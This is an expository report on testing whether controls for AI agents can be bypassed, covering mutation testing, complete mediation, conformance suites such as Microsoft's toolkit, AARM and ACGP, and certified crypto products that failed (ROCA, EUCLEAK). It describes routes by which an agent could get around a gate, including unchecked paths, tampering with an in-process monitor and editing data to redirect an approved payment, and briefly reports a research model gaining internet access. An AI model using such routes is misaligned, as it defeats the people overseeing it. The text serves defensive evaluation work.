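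*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants from six years of this practice. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote for it, and the fewer new mutants survived. Tests did not increase in this way for files where developers saw only coverage results. The comparison was not randomised, but Petrović and colleagues checked and rejected several other explanations, such as the size of the code changes.

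They then asked whether mutants could have prevented 1,502 high-priority bugs. For each bug, they generated all the mutants their operators allowed in the affected lines, both before and after the fix. For 1,043 bugs, or 70 percent, they found a mutant that survived in the buggy version but was detected by the tests accompanying the fix. In those cases, the system could have shown the developer a relevant mutant when the bug was introduced, but the developer would still have had to write the right test.

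Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 of the other bugs by hand. A stronger or additional operator might have helped with 27 of them, but they knew of no suitable operator for the remaining 23, which included subtle changes to configurations. They add that the method cannot address bugs in specifications or protocols. Mutation testing can help show whether a program implements an algorithm correctly, but not whether the algorithm is the right one.

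Meta has tried to generate more relevant mutants by describing what it is worried about. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) presents ACH, a system that uses the language model Llama 3.1 70B. The model first writes a faulty version of a class, which violates users' privacy in a similar way to an earlier bug. It then judges whether the faulty version behaves differently from the original, and writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

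ACH processed 10,795 classes and produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests did not detect. It classified 4,660 of them as non-equivalent and generated 571 new tests. Nearly half of these tests, 277, would have seemed worthless if judged by line coverage alone. At trial events for Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers accepted 73 percent of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36 percent relevant to privacy.

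Equivalent mutants were common, and a quarter of all mutants were trivially identical to the original. When the model classified a mutant as equivalent, it was right 79 percent of the time, but it identified only 47 percent of the equivalent mutants. Simple automatic preprocessing raised these figures to 95 and 96 percent. Classification mistakes matter less here than in a mutation score, because a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant proves that the two differ.

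ACH keeps only tests that pass on the current code. These tests protect the code against future mistakes, but if it already violates someone's privacy, a test that exposes the violation fails and ACH discards it.

### What mutation has found in conformance suites

RISC-V is an open specification of the instructions a processor must understand, and it has an official conformance suite. Researchers ran this suite against mutants tailored to RISC-V, found several serious gaps, and generated tests to close them. In *Closing the RISC-V Compliance Gap*, Herdt, Große and Drechsler (2020) also found that the suite checked that defined instructions worked but neglected illegal ones, so it could miss behaviour that a designer had added by accident. They automatically generated tests, including some with illegal instructions, and found new bugs in several simulators.

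One of these was the official reference simulator. This is also a problem for mutation testing, which treats the original program as correct. If the reference is faulty, the suite's writers may discard a good test because the reference fails it.

The WebGPU standard, which lets web pages use a computer's graphics processor, includes rules about the order in which parallel threads see each other's changes to memory. Suppose one thread writes a payment and then sets a flag to "ready". If the program synchronises the threads properly, a second thread that sees the flag must also see the payment. A faulty graphics processor may break this rule so rarely that even a long test misses it, so researchers had to measure whether tests could provoke such rare violations.

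*MC Mutants* (2023) mutates the test by removing some of the synchronisation, which makes legal a result that the original test forbids. If the test setup still never produces this result, it would probably also miss a processor that produces it illegally, so passing the original test is weak evidence. By tuning the setup to detect more of these mutants, the researchers made testing about a thousand times faster and needed only 64 seconds per test. They found two bugs in WebGPU implementations, one of which led to a change in the specification, and the official conformance suite adopted the method.

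Samdaliri, Yao and Jayarajah (2026), in *Dynamic Conformance Testing of WebGPU Through Specification-Driven Mutation*, mutated the same suite's tests to look for bugs directly. The official tests mostly cover well-formed use. Samdaliri and colleagues used rules extracted from the specification to create further tests, some valid and some deliberately invalid. These exposed three reproducible bugs in Chromium, the browser Google Chrome is based on, including one that corrupted memory.

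Mutants can also show which parts of a product's output a suite checks. *Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries* (2026) uses them to determine which field of a program's result each evaluation method reads. That question has a definite answer even if the mutants don't resemble real faults. A tester could do the same with a mutant gate that returns "refused" but transfers the money anyway. If the suite still passes, none of its tests checks the bank account.

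A mutant sometimes survives because the specification is ambiguous rather than because a test is missing. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark of test suites that AI agents write from specifications, separates mutants that violate a clear requirement from mutants that reveal an ambiguity. If the gate's specification said only that "an action requires an approval", a mutant gate that counts approvals might survive because the specification permits it. The remedy is to clarify the specification and then write the test.

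The share of mutants a suite detects can depend heavily on who chooses them. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) describes a suite of twelve checks for software that AI agents run on. The suite detected all five mutants that its developers had written alongside it. They then froze the suite and asked an outsider for ten more. The outsider knew how the system worked and what the checks were called, but had not seen their contents. The suite detected five of the ten, while the correct version of the software still passed all twelve checks.

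The suite detected five of the ten mutants that an outsider wrote to defeat it. Because the mutants were adversarial, this result does not estimate how many ordinary faults the suite would detect. But it shows that a perfect score may mean little when the same people write the tests and the mutants. Some of the detections were also lucky. For instance, one mutant identified duplicate messages by the wrong number, and the only check that detected it was meant to test something else.

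### Checks that nobody wrote

Mutation operators change existing code. If a programmer forgot to write a check, there is no check to mutate, so a suite can get a perfect mutation score without detecting the omission.

Suppose the bank's software has one function that requests approval from the gate, and the code for every kind of payment is supposed to call it. The code for transfers and refunds does, but the programmer forgot the call for scheduled payments. The mutation operators produce mutants inside the function, and tests of transfers detect them all. Two more mutants delete the call from transfers and from refunds, and the suite detects both. In the code for scheduled payments, the operators can delete the instruction that sends the money, and a test that checks whether the money arrives will detect that too. The suite scores 100 percent even though scheduled payments still go through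 without approval.

Just and colleagues found four faults of this kind among the 63 that matched no mutant. In one, a charting program had a function that checked for missing data before counting categories, but one piece of code read the data directly instead of calling that function. Other tests already detected every mutant in the function, so the test that exposed the fault did not raise the mutation score.

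A tester who has a correct version of the program can delete the call for scheduled payments and see whether any test fails. Stein and colleagues also worked from repaired code to buggy code, and deleting a function call was by far the most common step in their sequences. But a supplier whose program has never had the call cannot produce this mutant by deletion.

Google's figure of 70 percent is more encouraging because Petrović and colleagues counted only mutants that already existed in the buggy version. A mutant near the missing code can prompt a developer to write a test that happens to expose the omission. But the figure covers bugs of every kind, and Petrović and colleagues do not give a separate figure for missing checks. The suite's writers can also mutate a correct reference implementation by removing the approval check from each kind of payment in turn. This shows whether the suite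 would detect each omission, provided that the reference contains every route a vendor's product can use to send money.

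## Testing the claim that no action bypasses a control

The property of no bypass requires every action of a given kind to pass through the control meant to check it. A bank whose scheduled payments never go through its approval check lacks this property, even if the check works correctly on every payment that reaches it.

### Reference monitors and complete mediation

Computer security has had a standard account of this property since the 1970s. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described the reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to use data or devices against a record of who may do what. Anderson required that nobody can tamper with the mechanism, that programs cannot avoid it, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*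 (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the second requirement its usual name, complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access to every object.

Developers of controls for AI agents use the same terms. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents ARM, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and can refuse a call. The argument for complete mediation rests on ARM's position: in the deployment described, the agent has no other connection to the tools. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) writes the requirement as a formula. For a protected action a,

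¬∃p [Reachable(p) ∧ EffectEq(p, a) ∧ BypassesAuth(p, a)].

In words, the agent can reach no route p that has the same effect as a but avoids the authorisation for a. Scheduled payments at the bank violate this condition, because the agent can schedule a payment that takes money out of the account, just as a transfer would, without any check by the gate.

### What tests of the gate leave open

Suppose two banks install identical gates, but one bank also has a faulty route that lets scheduled payments bypass its gate. A tester who sends inputs to the gates will record the same traces at both banks, however many tests the suite contains, because scheduling a payment is not an input to the gate. Even a complete suite, such as one from the W-method, would prove only that both gates work.

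The claim that no action bypasses a control is a safety property, so a single run can refute it. For example, a tester can schedule a payment without an approval and check whether money leaves the account. The tester has to know that this route to a payment exists and be able to see the account. Because the test tries only one route, a pass does not establish the claim for the other routes the agent can reach.

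An AI agent can have an open-ended set of routes to the same effect. To delete a file, it might call a deletion tool, run a shell command or write a short program. *Metis* (2026), which describes another control program for agents, notes that tools with different checks can produce equivalent effects, so a gate must report which routes it covers.

Using a real agent further complicates testing because the agent may decline to act. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a draft from an organisation that sets standards for testing security products, asks testers to record a model's own refusal separately from a block by the product. If the model refuses to schedule the payment, the test has not tried the route, and the result for the control should be recorded as inconclusive.

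### Arguments from design and code

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products, treat bypass mainly as a question about design. From the second of seven assurance levels upwards, the developer must supply an architecture description that shows why nobody can bypass the product's security functions, and evaluators examine the argument. Version 2 listed resistance to bypass among the product's functional requirements. Version 3 moved it to the evidence about design, because testers mostly have no interface through which they could observe it. Evaluators also try to break in, but these attempts only supplement the developer's argument.

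An argument about the design applies to the code only if the code matches the design. In the early 2000s, developers were adding hooks to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A hook is a call to a security module, which can refuse an operation such as opening a file. The kernel performs sensitive operations in many places, and a developer can easily forget to add a hook at one of them. In 2002, three IBM researchers published two studies that looked for such mistakes in different ways.

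In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, Xiaolan Zhang, Antony Edwards and Trent Jaeger labelled each object in the source code "unchecked" until it had passed a hook, and declared that sensitive operations accept only "checked" objects. A tool reported the places where an unchecked object could reach a sensitive operation, including in code that rarely runs. One report helped uncover a flaw that an attacker could exploit. When a program asked to lock a file, it identified the file by a number. The kernel looked up the number and the hook checked the file it found, but a later function looked up the number again. Between the check and the second lookup, another thread could make the number refer to a different file, and the kernel would lock that file without checking it.

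In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang recorded which hooks and operations the kernel executed while it ran. They assumed that most hooks were placed correctly, so an operation was worth checking if it followed one set of hooks in most runs but a different set in others. They found anomalies in the hooks for kernel version 2.4.16.

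Each method can miss errors that the other detects. The static analysis showed whether some hook came before an operation, but not whether it was the right hook. The runtime logs showed which hooks had fired, but only in code that the researchers had run. A log of an ordinary file-locking request would have looked correct, because the hook fires and the kernel then locks the same file. The kernel locks a different file only if another thread intervenes at the right moment.

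A bypass can also go through the same interface that testers use. libssh is a software library for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. When a client logs in, it sends an authentication request, and the server replies with a message that means "authentication succeeded". In October 2018 the library's developers disclosed that a client could send this success message to the server, which would then treat the client as logged in without a password.

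The code for checking passwords worked. Tests with a correct and an incorrect password would both have passed, because both start with the request that the server expects. The flaw had been in the server code since version 0.6, released in 2014, and no test in regular use caught it for more than four years. The message that triggered it was part of the published protocol, so a tester who sent every type of message in every state, as the W-method does, would have exposed the flaw by sending that message once at the right moment.

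### What Microsoft's conformance suite covers

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks an agent's tool calls against a policy before they take effect. Under requirement B-1 of Baseline, its lowest conformance level, the product must intercept every tool call before execution and must not allow any bypass paths. Microsoft verifies conformance with nine test files, one for each specification, and labels each test with the section it covers. For B-1, Microsoft cites Section 10 of the policy engine specification, and its sample output includes a passing test for that section, `test_pre_execution_interception_mandatory`.

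Section 10 of Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026) defines a request, which carries a tool's name and arguments, and a result, which indicates whether the call may proceed. It also specifies four checks that the standard interceptor runs in order. The interceptor denies the call if the policy requires human approval, if the tool is not on a list of allowed tools, if the arguments match a forbidden pattern, or if the agent has used up its quota of calls. If several interceptors are chained, all of them must allow the call.

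A test can check all these rules by sending requests to an interceptor and comparing the results with the expected ones. For example, if only web searches are allowed, the interceptor should deny a request to send a payment. But neither Section 10 nor the specification's list of conformance requirements contains a rule about calls that never reach an interceptor. A product can therefore satisfy everything in the section that B-1 cites and still leave scheduled payments unchecked.

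The example program in Microsoft's *Testing Guide* has the same gap. The program sends a web search request to the kernel, the toolkit's central control component, which allows it. It then sends a shell command that would delete every file, which the kernel blocks. Both actions reach the kernel only because the program sends them there. If a developer writes an agent that calls the shell directly, the kernel receives no request and cannot block the command.

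The next level, Standard, comes closer to addressing whether every route to an action passes through a control. It requires adapters for agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, and every framework-specific path must go through the adapter's interceptor. Microsoft (2026) explained at the toolkit's launch that its integrations attach to extension points the frameworks already offer. A test of an adapter can show that a tool call made through the framework triggers the check, but it does not cover a function that the agent's program calls without using the framework.

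Microsoft's list of its own implementations also shows why a reader should ask which tests support a conformance level. The Standard level covers six specifications. Microsoft lists its .NET library at this level with conformance tests for two of them, and its TypeScript library with tests for three. Neither library is listed with tests for the framework adapter specification.

Some actions can pass through an engine that conforms perfectly:

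- If nobody has loaded a policy, the engine must allow every action. An engine that denied them would violate the specification.
- If a rule refers to a field that the request lacks, the rule does not match. Suppose a rule denies payments whose "amount" exceeds 10,000 euros, but the software for scheduled payments calls the field "value". The rule has no effect, and under the default settings the engine allows the payment.
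- If an action's file path lies outside the configured folder, the engine must return an empty set of policies. The specification does not settle whether it should then allow or deny the action.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges the danger of missing policies. In its example, a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load the policy files, and the dashboard shows the status "governed" although no rule is in force. The toolkit is required to deny an action when policy evaluation fails with an error, but no error occurs in this case.

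Anderson's condition that nobody can tamper with the monitor is also hard to meet in this design. Microsoft (2026) says in a May post that the toolkit adds its controls in the same process as the agent. The policy engine specification warns that a compromised agent could then alter the information the engine uses to make decisions. For high-security uses, it recommends evaluating policies in a separate process or signing the information.

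Microsoft says regulated buyers and auditors ask, "can you prove the agent was governed?", and presents a conformance claim as the answer. The claim is that an implementation correctly intercepts actions, evaluates them, enforces the decisions and keeps records that reveal tampering. To register a Baseline or Standard claim, a developer runs the suite, links to a run in which all tests passed, names a contact and reports at least one deployment, which may be a trial. None of these steps requires the developer to list the routes by which the agent can act.

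The toolkit's records do not fill this gap. Each entry contains a checksum of the one before it, so an auditor can detect a changed entry. But a payment that never reached the toolkit has no entry, and the chain of checksums is still valid without it. The toolkit's limitations document describes a narrower product, middleware that controls actions in the application without the isolation that an operating system can provide. Microsoft recommends adding containers and network rules to catch attempts to escape.

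### AARM, ACGP and their test cases

Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) is an open specification for products that check agents' actions before they take effect. Herman Errico introduced it. A Cloud Security Alliance working group now develops it, according to the alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*. The first requirement in AARM's *Conformance Requirements* is that the system must intercept every action an agent initiates: "No action may bypass the control plane." AARM calls this non-negotiable because a system that lets any action through unintercepted provides no meaningful guarantee.

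*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) describes how to verify the requirement. The tester configures a rule that denies an action, submits a matching action, and checks that it does not execute and that the system produces a denial receipt. The tester then configures a condition for deferring an action and checks that the system suspends the action without any effects. This procedure would catch a gate that returns "refused" but still makes the payment, which a test of the reply alone would miss. But the bank with unchecked scheduled payments could pass both tests, because the tester submits the actions to the control and the scheduled payments never go through it.

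Errico is open about the routes that each type of product leaves uncovered:

| Location of the control | Known gaps | Bypass resistance | Can conform on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent and its tools | Direct web requests, database connections, local files, shell commands | High | Yes |
| Library inside the agent's program | Code without hooks, native code, tools added later | Medium | Yes |
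| Operating system kernel | Sees system calls but not what they mean to the user | Very high | No |
| Service of the agent's vendor | Whatever the vendor's hooks omit | Depends on the vendor | If the hooks suffice |

A control in the kernel is the hardest to bypass, but it cannot conform on its own. It can detect that a program opens a connection, but not that the agent is emailing customer data the user never asked it to send, and other AARM requirements depend on judgments of that kind. A gateway can conform even though an agent with a shell may be able to go around it. Errico rates a gateway's resistance to bypass as high, provided that the network forces all tool traffic through it. A test in the vendor's laboratory cannot establish that the customer's network does this. Errico recommends combining several layers, with the kernel as a backstop.

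Vendors can read more into conformance than the test cases support. To claim conformance, a vendor compiles evidence for each requirement, runs the system in production and submits the evidence for a report. Airia (2026), which sells a gateway for AI agents, announced that AARM conformance certifies that its product intercepts every agent-initiated action before execution. The two test cases in Errico's paper would not support that claim, which would require evidence about every route in each customer's installation.

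ACGP, another protocol for supervising AI agents, relies on test vectors, each with a fixed input and an expected output. ACGP's *Conformance* (2026) requires a product to pass all of them before anyone may claim conformance. One sample vector contains five weighted scores and an expected overall score of 0.8825, with a permitted error of 0.0001. The weighted average is 0.886, so a product that calculates correctly would fail. ITU calls this kind of mistake a test case error.

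A test vector begins with data the evaluator has already received, so it cannot represent an action that never reaches the evaluator. ACGP's *Known Limitations* describes this gap. For some actions, the evaluation runs entirely within a library on the agent's side. A compromised library can suppress the record of an action, invent scores or skip safety checks, and the server cannot detect this. ACGP recommends that the server check a sample of these evaluations but does not require it. It also defers formal verification of its safety properties to a future version.

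### Searching for the routes

A suite can come closer to establishing the claim if it starts from the effect the control is meant to restrict and looks for every way to produce it. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration agent for bank support. Its developers had built a correct, tested authorisation gate for deposit accounts, but the services added later for loans, brokerage and client records didn't call it. Another Microsoft tool, ASSERT, exposed this by generating test conversations from the general requirement that nobody may read or change a sensitive customer's data without verified authorisation.

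Because the requirement did not mention deposit accounts, the generated tests also covered the other services. On 72 test prompts, the agent violated the requirement in 8 percent of cases. A more cautious prompt for the agent reduced this to 6 percent, and a common rule for all services reduced it to zero. The rule uses each record's risk tier rather than the service the record comes from, so a new service that supplies the same field needs no new code.

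The published rule still depends on what the services supply. It applies to tools on a list of reading tools, and it treats a record without a risk tier as standard. If developers added a mortgage service and forgot the risk tier field, the rule would not protect that service's sensitive customers, and the original tests would still pass. A tester can test for this by removing the field from a sensitive record and expecting a refusal. A stricter rule would refuse any record that lacks the field.

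Developers can also plant bypasses to test whether a suite detects them, as they do with mutants that delete a check. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) used 24 mutants to test whether its method detects faults in route coverage. It also ran 384 scenarios, each in two configurations, in which an agent attempts an action through a different interface. The system denied all 768 attempts. The scenarios came from a fixed collection, so the result covers only registered interfaces.

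*Who Holds the Pen?* limits the claim to the routes its developers have mapped. They draw a graph of the tools, wrappers, subprocesses and stored files that an agent can reach, and look for a route to a protected action that avoids the authorisation. A model checker could search this graph automatically. Their tests of alternate routes and of fallback routes each found two bypasses in 176 attempts. Across all tests they found eleven, and they withheld the no-bypass claim from the routes and interfaces concerned. For the rest, the claim holds only if the graph includes every reachable route with the same effect. A test cannot confirm this, because it would have to try routes the developers do not know about.

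A count of routes can be badly wrong. An earlier version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds a gate for agents into an operating system, stated that all 123 of the system's paths were mediated. Its author later wrote a program to list the reachable paths on the running system. The program found 59, of which 43 passed through a check, and the author withdrew the claim. Complete mediation still held for two interfaces, including the one for agents' tools, but six paths through system calls had no gate. The new count covers only synchronous paths, in which the caller waits for the operation to finish, so it could miss an action that an agent schedules for later, like the bank's scheduled payments.

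Automatic analysis of the source code can help, as it did for Linux. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) uses a program that flags any direct call to a registered sensitive function outside the official wrapper. The program cannot follow calls whose target is chosen only while the software runs, and it does not look inside third-party code. The paper therefore describes the program as protection only against accidental bypass. For the bank, the program would flag the scheduled-payment code if that code called the ordinary payment function directly, but not if it called a third-party library that sends the money.

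### Giving only the gate the credentials

All these searches are meant to show that no code sends a payment without calling the gate. A different design prevents such code from moving money. The bank's payment system accepts an order only if it carries a secret key, and only the gate has that key. If a programmer forgets to call the gate for scheduled payments, those payments fail and customers complain, but no money leaves without approval.

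This also makes the testers' task more manageable. They can send the payment system one order without a key, one with an expired key and one with the agent's own key, and check that it rejects all three. They can also ask the bank for a list of every key the payment system accepts and who holds it. That list is likely to be much shorter than the list of routes through the bank's software, and it does not grow when someone writes another program without a key.

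Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, turn this design into a lemma. In their system, a gateway decides whether an action is allowed, an effector carries it out, and a recorder keeps a signed log. The lemma makes four assumptions about a declared boundary, for example the bank's payment records:

1. Only the effector's credentials can commit a lasting change inside the boundary.
2. Before each change, the effector reports it to the recorder and waits for a sealed acknowledgment.
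3. No other credentials can commit such a change.
4. Nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

Every change inside the boundary therefore has a record that the recorder sealed beforehand. The first and third assumptions imply that the change must go through the effector. The second implies that the effector must have received an acknowledgment before making the change, and the fourth rules out a forged acknowledgment. A separate program, the validator, checks that every recorded change has a valid permission from the gateway. Together, the lemma and the validator can reveal any unauthorised change, but preventing one still requires the effector to refuse an action that lacks permission.

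Rhodes and Kang also ran 10,000 trials with artificial attacks, inserting direct changes that had no valid decision from the gateway, and the validator rejected every one. They write that such numbers "confirm the mechanism, not a security property". The attacks were in the log that the validator examined. If someone used stolen credentials to make a change without reporting it, the log would contain nothing to reject. Rhodes and Kang treat such a leak as a separate probability of failure, which depends on how well the organisation manages its credentials.

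Exclusive credentials are not the norm in the agent suites. Microsoft states that its toolkit does not track or revoke an agent's credentials. In its example, an agent receives a token for sending email in one task and still has it in the next, which does not require email. Anyone who compromises the agent during the second task can send email with a valid token. AARM recommends limiting credentials to what each action needs, but does not require this for AARM Core, the lower of its two conformance levels.

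Developers can also remove the agent's other connections. *Stop Means Stop* runs the gate and a tool in an isolated network environment. The tool's attempt to contact an outside computer directly fails because no network route exists, but the permitted path through the gate still works. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states the general condition that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. Isolation can also fail. In autumn 2026, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

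Formal proofs about agent controls often assume complete mediation, meaning that every effect passes through the control. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) proves that, under this assumption and if the checks are correct, its control enforces the rules whatever a language model proposes. The paper's tests of the running software cover selected cases in which it should refuse. Neither the proof nor the tests establish whether a particular installation contains a route around the control.

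Even if only the gate holds the key, an agent may be able to misuse the gate. Suppose an employee approves a payment to a supplier, and the gate looks up the supplier's account number in a database just before it sends the money. If the agent can edit that database, it can redirect the payment without obtaining the key or bypassing the gate. To prevent this, the approval has to include the account number, and the gate has to refuse the payment if the number has changed. A tester can check this by changing the number in the database between approval and payment.

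## Certified products that failed, and what had been tested

A bank that buys an approval gate or a payment card usually relies on a certificate rather than searching the product for bypasses itself. Researchers later found serious flaws in several certified products. These products behaved the same under test as in use, unlike Volkswagen's cars, so their flaws better show what evaluations miss.

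### What a certificate covers

Many security products are certified under Common Criteria or FIPS 140. Ukrop (2025) describes FIPS 140 as a scheme for cryptographic modules that began in the United States and Canada. These modules are the parts of products that encrypt data, sign messages and generate keys. In both schemes, a laboratory evaluates the product for the vendor, and an authority then decides whether to grant the certificate. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), more than 5,000 modules have passed since that programme began, and over 1,000 of these validations are active.

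Under Common Criteria, the vendor writes a security target, which describes the product and the protection the vendor claims it offers. The laboratory checks the product against this document. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) explains that the scheme focuses on how the vendor develops the product, assuming that a sound process will most likely produce a secure product. An evaluation takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Assurance levels range from EAL1 to EAL7, and higher levels require more scrutiny.

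The security target also states assumptions about where and how customers will use the product. Janovsky and colleagues mention a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect a device to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never attacked the network interface. If somebody later breaks into the camera over that network, the certificate is still correct because the attack is outside its scope. There is anecdotal evidence that some vendors narrow the scope on purpose because that is easier than fixing the product.

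A laboratory can also miss a flaw that is within scope, because it did not try the inputs that trigger the flaw or had no way to observe it.

### Hash functions and very long messages

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length. Programs compare these values to check whether a file has changed, and most digital signature schemes sign the hash value instead of the message. Under FIPS 140, NIST's algorithm tests send messages to an implementation and compare its outputs with the correct ones.

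Apple's cryptographic library CoreCrypto had passed these tests, and NIST had validated several versions of it. In 2020, Nicky Mouha and Christopher Celi reported a fault that affected 11 of the library's 12 hash functions. A message of four gigabytes or more caused an infinite loop (Mouha, 2025). The fault's severity score in the US vulnerability database was 7.5 out of 10.

NIST's tests had used messages of at most 65,535 bits, or about eight kilobytes. The shortest message that triggers the loop is about four gigabytes (2^32 bytes), roughly half a million times longer. A 32-bit counter returns to zero at 2^32, so the fault resembles the gate that works correctly until a counter overflows.

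The certificate covered the hash functions, and the SHA-256 standard allows messages far longer than four gigabytes. The failure was therefore within the certificate's scope, but the tests did not include a message long enough to trigger it. With such a message, a tester could easily have detected the infinite loop by setting a time limit, because the library would never have returned a hash value. NIST's new Large Data Test uses messages long enough to trigger the loop.

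Testing with longer messages does not cover every case either. Mouha and Celi (2023), in *A Vulnerability in Implementations of SHA-3, SHAKE, EdDSA, and Other NIST-Approved Algorithms*, describe a flaw in software for SHA-3, a newer hash function. An attacker could construct a second message with the same hash value as a given one, or a file that ran the attacker's code on any computer that hashed it with the flawed software. They introduced another test to detect this flaw, the Init-Update-Final Test, named after the three calls a program uses to start a hash, supply the message in pieces and collect the result.

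Whether a hash program works correctly can depend on how the caller divides the message into pieces, as well as on the message itself. Mouha gives the example of a program for the hash function BLAKE-256, which processes messages in blocks of 64 bytes. If the caller supplied one piece of exactly 64 bytes and another that was shorter, the program could leave out part of the message. The bug appeared in 2008, and nobody disclosed it until 2015. A message of 100 bytes can be divided into pieces in 2^99 ways, so a tester has to choose a few of them.

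### Keys that work and are still weak

An RSA key is built from two large secret prime numbers. Their product is public, and the key is secure only as long as nobody can work out the primes from it. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) disclosed that a library from the chip maker Infineon generated keys whose primes could feasibly be recovered this way. The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified to FIPS 140-2 and to Common Criteria EAL5+ (level 5 plus some requirements from higher levels).

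A functional test of a key checks that p and q are prime, that N has the right length, and that the public key accepts signatures made with the private key. Infineon's keys had all these qualities. Their weakness came from the way the library chose the primes. As Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out, every prime had the form

p = k · M + (65537^a mod M),

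where M is the product of the first n prime numbers and is the same for all keys of a given length. Only k and a vary.

This form was probably meant to save time. Because 65537 is a prime that does not divide M, p is never divisible by 2, 3, 5 or any other prime factor of M, so the chip rejects fewer candidates before it finds a prime. But the form also excludes most primes. If M were 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 = 210, for example, a prime larger than 7 could leave 48 different remainders when divided by M, while the powers of 65537 would leave only 12.

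The restriction gets much tighter as M grows. In a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits and M has 219. That leaves 37 bits for k, and a has 62, so the library chose each prime from about 2^99 possibilities instead of 2^256.

Trying 2^99 possibilities is still out of reach, so the attack uses an algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1996. It can compute the rest of p from about half of its bits:

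1. Replace M by one of its divisors, M′, which is just large enough to supply the required half. The primes still have the same form, but far fewer remainders are possible.
2. Guess a remainder of p modulo M′.
3. Let Coppersmith's algorithm compute the rest of p. If the result divides N, the attacker has the private key. Otherwise, try the next remainder.

In an Estonian talk about the flaw, Ansper (2017) said that breaking a 2048-bit key takes 2^34 guesses at about a fifth of a second each. Nemec and colleagues estimated that it takes about 140 years on one processor core, or 20,000 to 40,000 dollars of rented computing. Many processors can share the work and finish within days. Breaking a 1024-bit key cost 40 to 80 dollars.

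Functional tests miss this because "nobody can guess the primes" is a claim about all the keys a device could produce, like the information-flow policies discussed earlier. A device that always returned the same pair of large primes would pass any test that examines one key at a time. FIPS 140-2 did require that, for each prime p, both p − 1 and p + 1 have a factor of at least 101 bits, which protects against some older factoring methods. However, a prime can meet this condition and still come from a set that is much too small.

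Evaluators could have observed the flaw without opening the chip. Nemec and colleagues, who had neither the library's source code nor its compiled code, collected many keys from smart cards and noticed that the moduli left unevenly distributed remainders when divided by small primes. Once they knew the formula, they could detect the flaw from a single public key, because its modulus N also leaves a power of 65537 as its remainder modulo M. A random 512-bit N does so with probability 2^−154, and the check takes microseconds.

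The certificates for some of Infineon's chips named the RSA library explicitly, so the product that the laboratory evaluated included key generation. The evaluators missed the flaw because they did not look for the right problems. It is hard for outsiders to establish which tests they ran, since laboratories often keep their steps and results confidential. According to Nemec and colleagues, Infineon supplied the library only as compiled files, even for certification. They also criticise the certification scheme for awarding points when a design is difficult for attackers to obtain. Secrecy may keep some attackers from finding a flaw, but it also delays its discovery by others, and the vendor ships more devices in the meantime. In a sample of 130,152 Estonian identity cards, 55 percent had vulnerable keys.

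### A leak that survived about 80 evaluations

Another flaw in Infineon's library lasted even longer. Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a security laboratory, found it and published the attack in 2024 as EUCLEAK. NinjaLab reports that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. *EUCLEAK* cites a description of one affected chip family as suitable for certification up to EAL6+.

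The flaw concerns ECDSA, a widely used method of signing messages. To sign a message with the hash value h, the chip picks a fresh secret number k, derives a public number r from it and computes

s = k⁻¹ · (h + r · d) mod n,

where d is the secret key and n is a public constant. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve the equation for the secret key:

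d = r⁻¹ · (s · k − h) mod n.

The chip therefore has to hide k while it calculates the inverse k⁻¹. Euclid's algorithm, the usual method for finding an inverse, takes more steps for some numbers than for others. Inverting 2 modulo 101 takes two divisions, and inverting 62 takes seven. A careful implementation takes the same time for every number, but Infineon's did not. Roche placed a probe near the chip, recorded its electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes and computed the secret key. With that key, an attacker can clone a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to websites.

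Every signature from the chip was correct, so tests that examine only the output could not reveal the leak. But evaluators of secure chips also look for leaks through timing, power consumption and emissions, and the documents for such chips describe protections against these attacks. The failure was therefore in scope, and the evaluators could in principle have observed it.

The 80 evaluations were probably far from independent, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. They concerned products built on the same library, and under Common Criteria the certificate for a smart card can refer to the certificate for the chip inside it. Evaluators who rely on an earlier result inherit whatever the earlier evaluation missed. The 3/N bound would put the chance of an evaluation exposing the leak below about 3.7 percent, but only if each evaluation had independently had the same chance.

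Similar leaks have affected other certified chips. Janovsky and colleagues discuss three attacks that extract ECDSA keys: TPM-Fail and Minerva, both published in 2019, and a 2021 attack on Google's Titan security key. In the Minerva case, a smart card used a certified library with two sets of functions, one secure and one fast. The library's security target stated that the fast functions had no protection against attackers who measure power consumption. The card probably used the fast ones by mistake. The library behaved as its certificate described, and the error arose when it was combined with the rest of the card.

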